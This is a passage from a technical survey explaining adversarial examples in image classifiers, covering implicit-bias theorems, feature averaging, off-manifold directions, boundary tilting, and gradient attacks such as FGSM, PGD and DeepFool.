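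This condition rules out the robust network in the example. Its neuron for cluster j has weights equal to 0.0004 times the centre μ_j. At a KKT point, the matching offset would be +0.0004, but the robust network needs −2, so gradient flow cannot converge to that network from any starting point.

Frei and colleagues then show that at every KKT point, the positive neurons together have a large component along every positive centre. This is because each positive training example must have a score of at least 1, and clusters at nearly right angles can contribute hardly anything to one another's scores. The same holds for the negative neurons and the negative centres, and all these components are of similar size. A perturbation of length s that points against all the centres at once therefore changes the score by an amount of order s · √(k/d). Since the score is only of order 1, a perturbation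 of order √(d/k) is enough to reverse its sign. The same large components also make the network accurate on new examples, and the paper's title refers to this double effect.

The direction of the perturbation depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so it works for nearly every input and for every network that gradient flow might reach. The boundary is therefore far from arbitrary in this setting, since different starting weights lead to different networks that are all vulnerable to this perturbation.

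Adding neurons doesn't help either. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved, under certain assumptions, that a network needs many more weights to fit its data with a gentle slope than to fit them at all. But the cluster theorem of Frei and colleagues shows that training may not use those extra weights to flatten the slope. A nearest-neighbour classifier, by contrast, would be robust on tightly packed clusters, because its boundary runs halfway between training examples with different labels.

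The result extends *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022). That paper proved that when training examples are nearly orthogonal, every KKT point is fragile at those examples, even though networks with boundaries at a distance of order √d exist. Nearly orthogonal examples can't outnumber the dimensions, so the proof left open whether the fragility came from having too little data. It also covered only the training examples. Frei and colleagues removed both restrictions. Their clusters can contain any number of examples, as long as the centres are nearly orthogonal.

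### Feature averaging

KKT points describe the limit that training approaches as the number of steps goes to infinity. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps and worked out the weights it produces. In their data, the cluster centres are exactly at right angles to each other, and a typical example is as far from its centre as the centre is from the origin. The network has two layers, and training changes only the first. All its initial weights are very small.

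Li and colleagues proved that all positive neurons end up with nearly the same weights, a multiple of the sum of the positive centres. The same holds for negative neurons and the negative centres. They call this feature averaging, where each centre is a feature. The network is nearly 100% accurate on new examples, but its accuracy is nearly zero under perturbations of order √(d/k). Min and Vidal had conjectured earlier in 2024 that training produces a network of this form.

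Because the examples scatter widely, even random initial weights make each neuron active on some examples from every cluster. The first step of gradient descent therefore adds a component along every positive centre to the weights of every positive neuron. These components outweigh the tiny initial weights, so from then on every positive example activates all the positive neurons, and these neurons all receive the same updates. The logistic loss also keeps the clusters in balance, because a cluster with a lower score has a larger loss and so changes the weights more, which raises its score. The components along the different centres all grow roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps, and their ratios stay close to 1. No neuron specialises in one cluster at any point, because nothing in the two-class labels favours specialisation.

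Li and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, 1,000 training examples and 100 training steps. Each positive neuron aligned about equally with all five positive centres. Using 50,000 examples didn't change that. Clusters with unequal lengths or slightly correlated centres also gave averaged weights.

However, Li and colleagues tested learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and initial weight scales from 0.00001 to 0.001, and found that networks averaged their features only when both were small. He initialisation, a standard way to choose initial weights, would give a scale of about 0.026 for inputs of this size, well above the tested range. The theorem therefore describes one regime of training, and networks with ordinary initial weights may not average their features to the same degree.

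For photographs, Li and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They started with a ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer image network, that they had already trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced its final layer with a two-layer network containing 30 hidden neurons and trained only this new part. They defined each class's feature as the average output of the earlier layers for that class. After training on two labels, the neurons for one group aligned about equally with all five of its classes, whereas after training on ten labels, each set of neurons aligned mainly with a single class.

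The same pattern appeared with inputs from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. Both tests cover only the last step of classification, after a large network has already turned the pixels into well-separated features. They don't show that the earlier layers, where a change in pixels first has its effect, also average.

### What finer labels change

Li and colleagues proved that, in the idealised setting, training on labels for the individual clusters instead of two-class labels makes neurons specialise. They trained a network to identify each example's cluster, then obtained a two-class answer by subtracting its total confidence in the negative clusters from its total confidence in the positive ones. Each neuron's weights converged to a multiple of a single cluster centre. The resulting classifier withstood any perturbation shorter than √d/10. Since the centres are only about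 1.4 · √d apart, no classifier could improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Finer labels alone don't guarantee a robust network. Li and colleagues also constructed a network that identifies every cluster correctly, with a training loss close to zero, but fails under perturbations of order √(d/k). Its neuron for each cluster adds the sum of all the centres in the same class to that cluster's own centre. Finer labels therefore make a robust solution easier to reach, but gradient descent still has to select it from among the solutions that fit, and in this case its implicit bias helps it do so.

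To test deeper networks, Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 from scratch on the two-group version of CIFAR-10 and on MNIST with the digits grouped into odd and even. They compared networks trained on only two labels with networks trained on all ten, converting the ten-label scores into a two-class answer by adding and subtracting as before. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the loss gradient while keeping the perturbation within a budget. On both datasets, the networks trained on ten labels stayed more accurate under attack as the budget grew, whether the perturbation was measured in the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm.

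The experiment supports the prediction for 18-layer networks, but it doesn't isolate feature averaging as the cause. Ten labels carry more information per image than two, and that information could make a network more robust through some other mechanism. The benefit is also clearly limited, because ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on all ten labels and tiny perturbations still fool them.

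Li and colleagues suggest that averaging may also happen within a class. A network might combine many local features that people would recognise, such as parts of an object, into one pattern that predicts the class well but is easy to disturb. They cite two studies, by Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) and another team in 2024, which found that networks trained with outlines of object parts were more robust. Those networks also have to recognise the parts before classifying the object, so their design may explain some of the gain.

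### A different activation

The result also depends on how a neuron responds to its input. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) keeps the clustered data and the two-layer network but replaces ReLU with a polynomial ReLU, which raises the positive values to a power. It shows that gradient flow then leads to a network both accurate on new examples and robust. Smorodinsky and colleagues report that a second paper by Min and Vidal, from 2025, guarantees this for shallow networks, with a margin that stays a fixed fraction of the centres' length.

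The example with 100 clusters shows why raising each neuron's response to a power could help. In a network with one ReLU neuron per cluster and no offsets, the attacker changes the classification by activating 50 opposing neurons at about 2% of full strength. Their outputs add up to about 98%, which cancels what remains of the correct neuron's output. If the network squares each response, 2% becomes 0.04%, and 50 such responses add up to only 2%. The distance to the nearest point on the boundary then rises from 14 to about 71, the largest distance any classifier could achieve here. Squaring suppresses weak responses, as the offsets do in the robust ReLU network. This calculation shows only what such a network can represent, whereas Min and Vidal's result concerns what training finds.

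Their finding suggests that gradient descent alone does not explain fragile boundaries, since the same training method on the same kind of data gives a fragile boundary with one activation function and a robust one with another. Implicit bias depends on the training method, the network's design and the data, and changing any one of them can move the boundary.

### Simplicity bias

Feature averaging resembles simplicity bias, the broader tendency of gradient descent to fit the data with a simple rule when a more complicated one would fit equally well. Li and colleagues credit *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) with connecting this tendency to a lack of robustness. In the cluster example, the simple rule is a flat boundary through the origin, at a distance of 10 from every centre, while the robust boundary has to bend around 100 separate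 regions.

Other evidence suggests that training favours flat boundaries. Frei and colleagues list three papers from 2021 to 2023 on two-layer networks with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that lets a fraction of each negative value through. These papers prove that when a linear classifier can separate the data, and some further conditions hold, gradient flow turns the whole network into a linear classifier, even though the network could represent a curved boundary.

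A simple boundary can also be the most robust one, as the flat boundary is for the two points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Simplicity reduces the margin when the data have a structure that a simple rule can ignore, such as many separate clusters under one label. The theorems assume this structure, but whether photographs have it is an empirical question.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorem about ‖θ‖ holds for deep homogeneous networks, but the results about the distance from clusters to the boundary, including those of Min and Vidal (2025) and Smorodinsky and colleagues (2026), are proved for two-layer networks. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that slow convergence is unlikely to disappear in larger networks, since a large network can contain a small one, but they don't prove it. For deeper networks, the evidence comes from experiments, such as those with ResNet18.

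The assumptions about data are also strict. Under the conditions that Frei and colleagues set, a linear classifier separates the clusters almost perfectly, which no linear classifier comes close to doing on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10. They conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters, where no linear classifier would work, but they have not proved it. In the example with d = 10,000 and k = 100, their conditions also limit the typical distance between an example and its cluster's centre to about 0.24, when the centre has length 100. Li and colleagues allow far more scatter, but their proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k to the power 10. For ten clusters that is roughly ten billion dimensions, although they observed averaging in experiments with 3,072 dimensions.

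Adding up cluster directions can make a boundary fragile where a robust one was available, but the idealised form in the cluster theorem doesn't account for boundaries as close to the inputs as those of real networks. The theorem's perturbation is of order 1/√k relative to the length of a cluster centre, where k is the number of clusters. Its conditions keep k below about a tenth of the input dimension. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so k is at most about 307 and 1/√k is at least about 6%. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks typically fail within the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is less than 2% of a typical image's length.

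In the cluster example, the training data also include examples along every centre direction, so gradient descent can use them to set the weights in those directions. But the example has 10,000 dimensions and only 100 centres. If the examples hardly scatter around their centres, the training data contain almost no variation in the other 9,900 directions, and the weights there may stay at their initial values.

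## Directions in which the training data do not vary

Gradient descent changes a weight only if the weight affects the loss on some training example. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, the gradient for weight w_j on one example is −y·x_j/(1 + e^q), where x_j is the input value that w_j multiplies and q = y(w · x). If x_j is zero in every training example, this gradient is zero at every step, so w_j keeps its random initial value, but an attacker can still change x_j.

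A pixel in the corner of an MNIST digit may be black in every training image, so training never changes its weight. Training can also leave a combination of weights unchanged. If two neighbouring pixels have equal values in every training image, their weights always receive the same update, so the difference between the weights keeps its initial value. No training example has then influenced how the classifier responds to a difference between these pixels.

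Researchers usually describe such regularities with a data manifold, which is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional counterpart that natural data lie on or near. Suppose someone photographs a cup on a turntable under a lamp with a dimmer. The angle and the brightness determine each picture, so the pictures form a two-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space. At any picture, two directions run along the surface, and the other 3,070, called off-manifold directions, lead away from it.

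### A linear example with 3,072 coordinates

Suppose inputs have d = 3,072 coordinates. Every positive example is at √d = 55.4 on the first axis, every negative example is at −55.4, and all other coordinates are zero. The best boundary is 55.4 away from both classes. The initial weights are random with mean 0 and variance 1/d, a standard choice, so their typical size is 0.018. Training stops when the scores reach 5 and −5, which means 99.3% confidence.

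The first weight must then be 5/55.4, or 0.09. The other 3,071 weights still have their initial values, which are individually tiny but together have a length of about 1, so the whole weight vector has a length of about 1.004. The boundary is therefore about 5 away from the examples instead of 55. The shortest path to it changes the first coordinate by 0.45 and each of the others by about 0.09. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction would typically change the score by only 0.09.

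If the initial weights are ten times smaller, the part of the weight vector that training leaves unchanged has length 0.1. The length of the whole vector falls to 0.135, and the distance to the boundary rises to about 37. The two classifiers give each training example the same score as each other, so their training loss is the same.

With further training, the boundary still approaches the widest margin, as Soudry and colleagues proved, but extremely slowly. At a learning rate of 0.001, the score reaches 5 after about 50 steps. The margin reaches half its maximum when the score reaches 32, which takes about 26 trillion steps. Slow convergence therefore reduces the margin by about 90% here, compared with about 4% in the small network that Smorodinsky and colleagues studied.

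### The same effect in a two-layer network

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that networks with one hidden layer have the same weakness. They used the two-layer ReLU network described earlier, with m neurons, no offsets and score N(x). The output weight u_i of neuron i is set at random to 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed. The neuron's input weights w_i start at random values with variance 1/d, and gradient descent trains them on the logistic loss. The training examples lie in a linear subspace P, a flat set through the origin, with d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ dimensions at right angles to P. The result holds for any number of examples in P, with any labels and arrangement, and training can stop at any time. The theorems about clusters and nearly orthogonal examples restrict the data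 much more and describe the limit of endless training.

For one training example x, the gradient for w_i is a multiple of x if neuron i is active, and zero if it isn't. Since x lies in P, every update lies in P too, so the part of w_i at right angles to P, written ŵ_i, never changes.

Take any point x₀ in P, and let k be the number of neurons that are active there. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the initial weights, the slope of the score in the off-manifold directions is at least

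√(kℓ / (2md)).

In the formula, k/m is the share of neurons that are active, and ℓ/d is the share of dimensions that lead off the manifold. These fractions come from the off-manifold part of the slope, which is the sum of u_i · ŵ_i over the active neurons. Each ŵ_i has ℓ random coordinates with variance 1/d, and multiplying by u_i divides the variance by m. The ŵ_i do not affect which neurons are active at x₀, so the k terms are independent and their variances add. The squared length of the sum is therefore about kℓ/(md), and the theorem guarantees at least half of that.

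If the data lie in a 216-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space and half the neurons are active, the slope is guaranteed to be at least 0.48 and is typically 0.68. If the slope stayed constant at 0.68, a score of 5 would fall to zero after a move of about 7.

But the slope of a ReLU network can change as neurons switch on and off, so a steep slope at x₀ doesn't prove that the boundary is near. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation directly. For a point with a positive score, they add up ŵ_i for all neurons with a negative output weight, subtract ŵ_i for all neurons with a positive one, and scale the result. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each neuron responds mainly to its own term. Before scaling, that response is about ℓ/d, while the other neurons' terms together contribute about √(ℓm)/d. If ℓ is much larger than m, the perturbation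 raises the input of every neuron with a negative output weight and lowers the input of every neuron with a positive one.

Melamed and colleagues prove that such a perturbation reverses the sign of the score and has a length of at most

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to the score. The probability is at least 1 − 5(m·e^(−ℓ/16) + 1/√d). If k′/m and ℓ/d stay constant as d grows, the length is proportional to the score. Training practically stops once the lowest score among the training examples is of order log²(d), because the gradients are then minute. An input with coordinates of size 1 has length √d, which grows much faster. For examples with the lowest scores, the perturbation therefore becomes a vanishing fraction of the input's length.

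The guarantee is weak for images the size of CIFAR-10's. With 216 data dimensions, a score of 5 and k′ equal to a quarter of m, it allows a perturbation of length about 235, four times the length of the input. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which limits the network to eight neurons. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a technical limitation of their proof. Without the proof's safety margins, a rough calculation for a wide network with half its neurons active gives a perturbation length of about 10, twice the score.

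The direction of the perturbation is the same for every point in P, apart from its sign, and depends only on the network's initial weights. A second network with different initial weights would have an unrelated direction, so leftover initial weights cannot explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. The boundary's position off the manifold is arbitrary in this setting, whereas the perturbation in the cluster theorem works against every network that gradient flow might reach.

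### Smaller initial weights and regularisation

One of two remedies for the leftover weights is to make the initial weights smaller. If their standard deviation is β, the off-manifold slope is at most β·√(2kℓ/m), with the same probability as before. Melamed and colleagues show that for β = 1/(d√2) the slope is at most 1/√d, so an input with a score of order 1 is at a distance of order √d from the boundary in off-manifold directions. For d = 3,072, these initial weights are 78 times smaller than the standard ones.

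The other remedy, ℓ2 regularisation, adds ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Each training step then multiplies the otherwise untouched weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. T steps multiply them by (1 − ηλ)^T, so how much this helps depends on the settings. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the weights shrink tenfold in about 46,000 steps. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, trained an MNIST network with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001 for 40 passes through the data in batches of 200. Those 12,000 steps shrink the untouched weights by only about 1%.

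Melamed and colleagues tried both remedies on seven points along a diagonal line in the plane. With an ordinary two-layer network, the boundary ran close to the points, on both sides of the line. When they divided the initial weights by three or added regularisation, the boundary crossed the line more steeply and stayed much further from the points. A five-layer network with all layers trained gave similar results.

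They also trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions, and on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. They divided the first layer's initial weights by larger and larger factors and attacked 200 points each time. As the factor grew, successful attacks needed longer perturbations, both when unrestricted and when restricted to directions perpendicular to the data subspace. Perturbations within the subspace stayed almost the same length. The results confirm the mechanism, including for deeper networks, but don't show how much it contributes to the fragility of networks trained on ordinary MNIST, because the projection removed all variation in the other 752 dimensions.

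### Directions with a little variation

Real images vary at least slightly in most directions. Melamed and colleagues measured this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. For MNIST, 86 directions account for 90% of the variance and 153 for 95%. For CIFAR-10, the figures are 98 and 216. The other 2,856 directions of CIFAR-10 account for the remaining 5%, so the average variance in one of them is about 250 times smaller than in one of the first 216. Weights in these directions receive only small gradients, so their initial values fade slowly.

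Training can also fit small variations in the data, which tilts the boundary towards directions in which the data vary little. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. They measure the tilt of a linear classifier by the angle between its weight vector and the line through the two class means. In the example with 3,072 coordinates, that angle is about 85 degrees. As in the two-point example, tilting the boundary towards a direction without variance changes no labels. If the data are normally distributed and have a millionth as much variance in the direction the boundary tilts towards as in the direction it tilts away from, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels.

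Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilting to overfitting, in which a classifier adapts to chance patterns in its training data. They made images of 100 by 100 pixels with noise in the left half and a right half that was black for one class and white for the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class used only the right half and did not tilt. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise but kept the labels. A classifier with regularisation misclassified 2.2% of the training images and tilted by about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the classifier used chance patterns in the pixels to separate even the noise images correctly. It tilted by 87 degrees, and barely visible changes were enough to fool it.

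On MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees. The weights came to depend more on low-variance directions, but never on the roughly 145 directions in which the digits don't vary at all, because overfitting requires some variation to fit. Gradient descent from random weights, by contrast, leaves random components in those directions. The two accounts therefore describe different sources of fragility, and a network could have both.

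Tanay and Griffin also found that regularisation protects the input margin only if it acts on raw pixel values. They rescaled the MNIST images so that every principal direction had equal variance, which greatly magnified those with the least variance. Some of the original variance in those directions was numerical rounding error. A regularised linear classifier trained on the rescaled images had a test error of 1.5%, but a change of order 10^(−18) in the original pixels was enough to push an image across its boundary.

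The theorem about untouched weights doesn't apply directly to most image networks because they are convolutional, so their first layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. A filter for 3 by 3 colour pixels has 27 weights, and patches of photographs vary in all 27 directions, so training changes all the weights. Curvature in the data also weakens the argument. As the cup turns, its pictures trace a curved surface, and a direction that leads off the surface at one picture may run along it at another. Weights in that direction then receive gradients too. Melamed and colleagues leave the extension to curved manifolds as an open problem and suggest convolutional networks for future work.

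### How many directions lead off the manifold

Even if training adjusts every weight, there may be too few examples to determine the score in every direction around the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, trace the problem to codimension, the number of input dimensions minus the number of dimensions of the data manifold. A classifier that withstands every ℓ2 perturbation up to ε must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. This tube has as many dimensions as the input space, even if the manifold has very few.

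Suppose the manifold is a flat square, and the training points form a grid on it such that every point of the square is within ε of a training point. A classifier may be correct throughout the ball of radius ε around each training point, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula implies that these balls fill at most a fraction π/d of the tube's volume, or about 3% for d = 100 and 0.1% for d = 3,072. Nearly all of that volume lies close to the tube's outer surface, almost ε from the square, and a ball reaches that far only directly above or below its centre. The calculation does not show what a network does in the rest of the tube, where it may still extrapolate correctly.

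To test the effect of codimension, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3. A boundary midway between them would be 1 away from both. They then added coordinates that were always zero, keeping the circles the same and the training points dense. The networks became steadily easier to fool as they added more coordinates. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled almost all of the same perturbed points correctly, because a move at right angles to the plane of the circles increases the squared distance to every training point by the same amount and so never changes which one is nearest. High codimension thus makes fragility possible, but whether it occurs depends on the type of classifier.

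Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also report that most adversarial perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because almost every direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a curve. The share of perturbations within 10 degrees was 97% at codimension 10, where about 41% of random directions would be that close, and 93% at codimension 500, where more than 99.9% would be.

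The same baseline matters for real images. Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k numbers and reconstructs it from them. Slightly changing each number in turn gives k directions along the approximate manifold. They compared three versions of the same gradient attack: one unrestricted, one limited to those k directions, and one limited to directions at right angles to them. The table gives the length of each restricted attack's perturbation as a multiple of the unrestricted attack's. The fourth column gives the multiple expected for attacks along the manifold if the score's slope were spread evenly over all n input dimensions.

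| Dataset | n | k | √(n/k) | Along the manifold | Off the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 |

Attacks off the manifold were almost as short as unrestricted ones, while attacks along it had to be four to six times as long. But this difference is close to what a slope spread evenly across all directions would produce, and only the CIFAR-10 network was steeper off the manifold than this baseline. A classifier unaffected by off-manifold changes would have a value of 1 in the fifth column. These networks are evidently affected by them, and there are at least 20 times as many directions off the approximate manifold as along it.

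The approximation is also rough. Shamir and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder on only two classes, and its reconstructions were an average distance of 7.88 from the original images. The unrestricted attack moved the images by only about 0.3, so the k directions belong to a surface much further from the image than the decision boundary is.

### Whether training pulls the boundary towards the data

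Shamir and colleagues propose that training brings the boundary close to the manifold. In their dimpled manifold model, the boundary resembles a thin metal sheet that starts in a random position, for example above a horizontal plane containing the data. Examples on the wrong side of the sheet push it towards the plane, while those on the correct side hardly push it. After this fast "clinging" phase, the sheet lies almost flat against the data. A slower "dimpling" phase then bends it slightly below the examples of one class and slightly above those of the other.

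A vertical wall between the classes would be more robust, but Shamir and colleagues argue that it is harder to train because it has to turn sharply wherever the label changes. If the score is steep in the off-manifold direction, shallow dimples in the boundary are enough to give each example a confident score, so the boundary stays close to each example.

They observed both phases in two-layer networks trained on data lying on a line in two dimensions or on a plane in three. For CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from the test images to the decision boundary of a ResNet50, a 50-layer image network. This distance fell rapidly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fluctuated without falling further. It was already small before training, so clinging explains at most part of why the boundary is close to the images.

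The fall in distance is still informative, because leftover weights alone would make the distance grow. In the linear example, the off-manifold slope stays at about 1 while the score typically grows from about 1 to 5, so training moves the boundary away from the data. The distance shrank in the ResNet50, so the slope must have grown faster than the scores, possibly because all layers of a ResNet50 train, whereas Melamed and colleagues fix the output weights. As the later layers' weights grow, they can amplify any random response to off-manifold changes that remains in the first layers. The measurement fits this explanation as well as it fits the dimpled manifold model.

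### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Some adversarial examples stay on the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the spheres with an attack that could not leave them. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for such errors in images. They created a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with each image shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated by random amounts. Because a known formula generates every image, they knew the manifold exactly.

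Stutz and colleagues first ran an ordinary gradient attack on the pixels of letter images. The closest point to each adversarial example on the manifold of correctly drawn letters was nearly always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold almost at right angles. Most random perturbations would too, since only a few numbers control each letter's position and shape. The researchers then attacked those numbers instead of the pixels, so every altered image was still a correctly drawn letter. This attack also found errors, though they describe them as significantly harder to find. They obtained similar results for handwritten characters, clothing and faces, using a generative network to approximate each manifold. The changes were meaningful to a viewer, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

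Off-manifold directions can't account for every adversarial example, because some adversarial examples lie on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues conclude that these are ordinary generalisation errors, the same kind that a classifier makes on new test images. When they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, robustness to on-manifold attacks improved along with test accuracy, but robustness to ordinary pixel attacks did not depend on the amount of training data. The second result is expected if pixel attacks exploit off-manifold directions, because additional images from the same manifold contain little information about the correct score away from it.

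## How following the loss gradient crosses the boundary

An attacker can find the weak directions around an image without knowing anything about the data manifold, because a single gradient gives the slope of the loss in every direction. A computer can calculate it in a fraction of a second.

### One loss, two gradients

The loss L depends on the weights θ and the image x. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights against the gradient ∇_θ L, while an attack raises it by moving the image along the gradient ∇_x L, which has one entry per pixel value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Backpropagation computes both gradients by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the loss back towards the input. An attacker who doesn't have the weights can often use another network's gradient instead.

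For the softmax loss and an image of class y, the input gradient is

∇_x L = Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇f_i − ∇f_y),

where p_i is the confidence in class i. Each wrong class contributes the direction that raises its score relative to the correct one, weighted by its confidence. For the earlier picture of a cat, with scores of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for ship, those weights are 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for ship. Unless the ship score is far steeper than the dog score, following the gradient mostly makes the picture more dog-like to the network.

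### The distance formula

Let F(x) = f_y(x) − f_j(x) be the lead of the correct class y over a rival class j. Moving along the boundary between them keeps F at zero, so F has no slope in any direction along it, and wherever the boundary is smooth, the gradient ∇F is perpendicular to it. From a point nearby, moving a distance s against ∇F lowers F by about s · ‖∇F‖. The lead therefore reaches zero after a distance of about

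|F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖.

This is exact for a linear classifier, where it is the margin formula used earlier. In the two-point example with t = 10, the gradient is (1, 10), so an attacker who follows it exploits the tilt of the boundary without having seen either point.

For a network, the formula is a good approximation if ∇F changes little between the image and the boundary. It also explains why an image classified with high confidence can still be close to the boundary. Doubling every score doubles both F and ‖∇F‖, which raises the confidence in the predicted class but does not move the boundary.

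### The fast gradient sign method

For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ, where g = ∇_x L(x).

The product g · δ is the sum of g_i δ_i over all pixel values. If no value may change by more than ε (an ℓ∞ budget), each term is largest when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε · sign(g), which to first order raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the g_i. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this as the fast gradient sign method. It changes pixels with small gradients as much as those with large ones, because the limit applies to each pixel value separately. If the ℓ2 norm of δ is limited to ε instead, the best perturbation is ε · g/‖g‖₂, which changes pixels with larger gradients more.

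The sign step is exactly the worst case for a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a sign step with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A change of this size is plainly visible on MNIST, but people can still read the digits. The same step made a maxout network, whose neurons each return the largest of several linear functions, misclassify 89.4% of test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

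An untargeted attack like this accepts any wrong class. For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t, computes the loss as if t were the correct label, and steps in the direction that lowers it: x − ε · sign(∇_x L(x, t)). *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues (2016) with the targeted version and with the idea of repeating the step. A targeted attack can also start from random noise instead of a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step to random noise, and a CIFAR-10 network classified the result as the chosen class with at least 50% confidence in 75.3% of attempts on average. The success rate was lowest for airplanes, at 24.7%.

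### Why random noise is so much weaker

Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. With ε = 8/255, changing a single pixel value shifts the score by at most 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314. The sign step makes all 3,072 contributions point the same way, so the score shifts by 0.96. If each sign is random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.017. The sign step's effect is therefore √3,072 ≈ 55 times larger, even though every pixel value changes by the same amount in both cases.

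The sign step can then easily push an image with a score of 0.8 across the boundary. With random signs, each pixel value would typically have to change by 1.44 to shift the score by 0.8, which is more than the full range of pixel values, 0 to 1.

In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured the same contrast in networks trained to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack fooled the networks on about 90% of test images. For each image on which the attack succeeded, the researchers drew 2,000 random perturbations up to a given multiple of the attack's length. With perturbations up to twice that length, at least one of the 2,000 changed the label for 0.17% of the images. The share rose to 2.6% at up to five times the length and 41% at up to ten times.

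Near a flat boundary, the chance that random noise crosses it provably shrinks exponentially with the dimension. For 3,072 dimensions and noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the chance is about 1.5 in 100 million per attempt, so 2,000 attempts should fool a network on hardly any images. The measured rate, 41% of images, is far higher. The boundaries may curve at that distance, or the attack may not have found the shortest perturbation. If its perturbations were about 1.6 times too long, a flat boundary would also give roughly 41%.

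Training with random noise is also a poor defense. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with a random ±0.25 added to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the digits altered by the sign step. In Sutton and colleagues' experiments, training with even large random perturbations barely reduced the networks' susceptibility and made them much less accurate.

### Projected gradient descent

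A single long step relies on the gradient at the original image, which may no longer be accurate further away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and computes a new gradient after each one. For the ℓ∞ norm it works like this:

1. Start at the image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
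4. Bring back any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The fourth step is the projection. The attack is meant to increase the loss, so the method is "descent" only on the negative of the loss.

This search could get stuck on a poor local maximum. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different maxima, but with similar losses for any one image. The maxima were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the directions to them from the image were nearly at right angles to each other. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-only attack would find much better maxima, though they couldn't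 rule out isolated ones that such attacks miss.

Some perturbations that crossed the boundary pointed slightly against the gradient at the original image, and overall agreement with that gradient weakened as the perturbation budget grew. The gradient at the image therefore gives one good direction for crossing the boundary, but many others also work.

### DeepFool

PGD limits the perturbation to a fixed size, while *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the distance formula to look for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. At each step, it computes the original class's lead F_k over every other class k, along with the gradient of that lead. It estimates the distance to each boundary as |F_k|/‖∇F_k‖, picks the nearest boundary, and moves the image to the linear approximation of that boundary. If the label hasn't changed, it repeats from the new point. At the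 end, it lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary.

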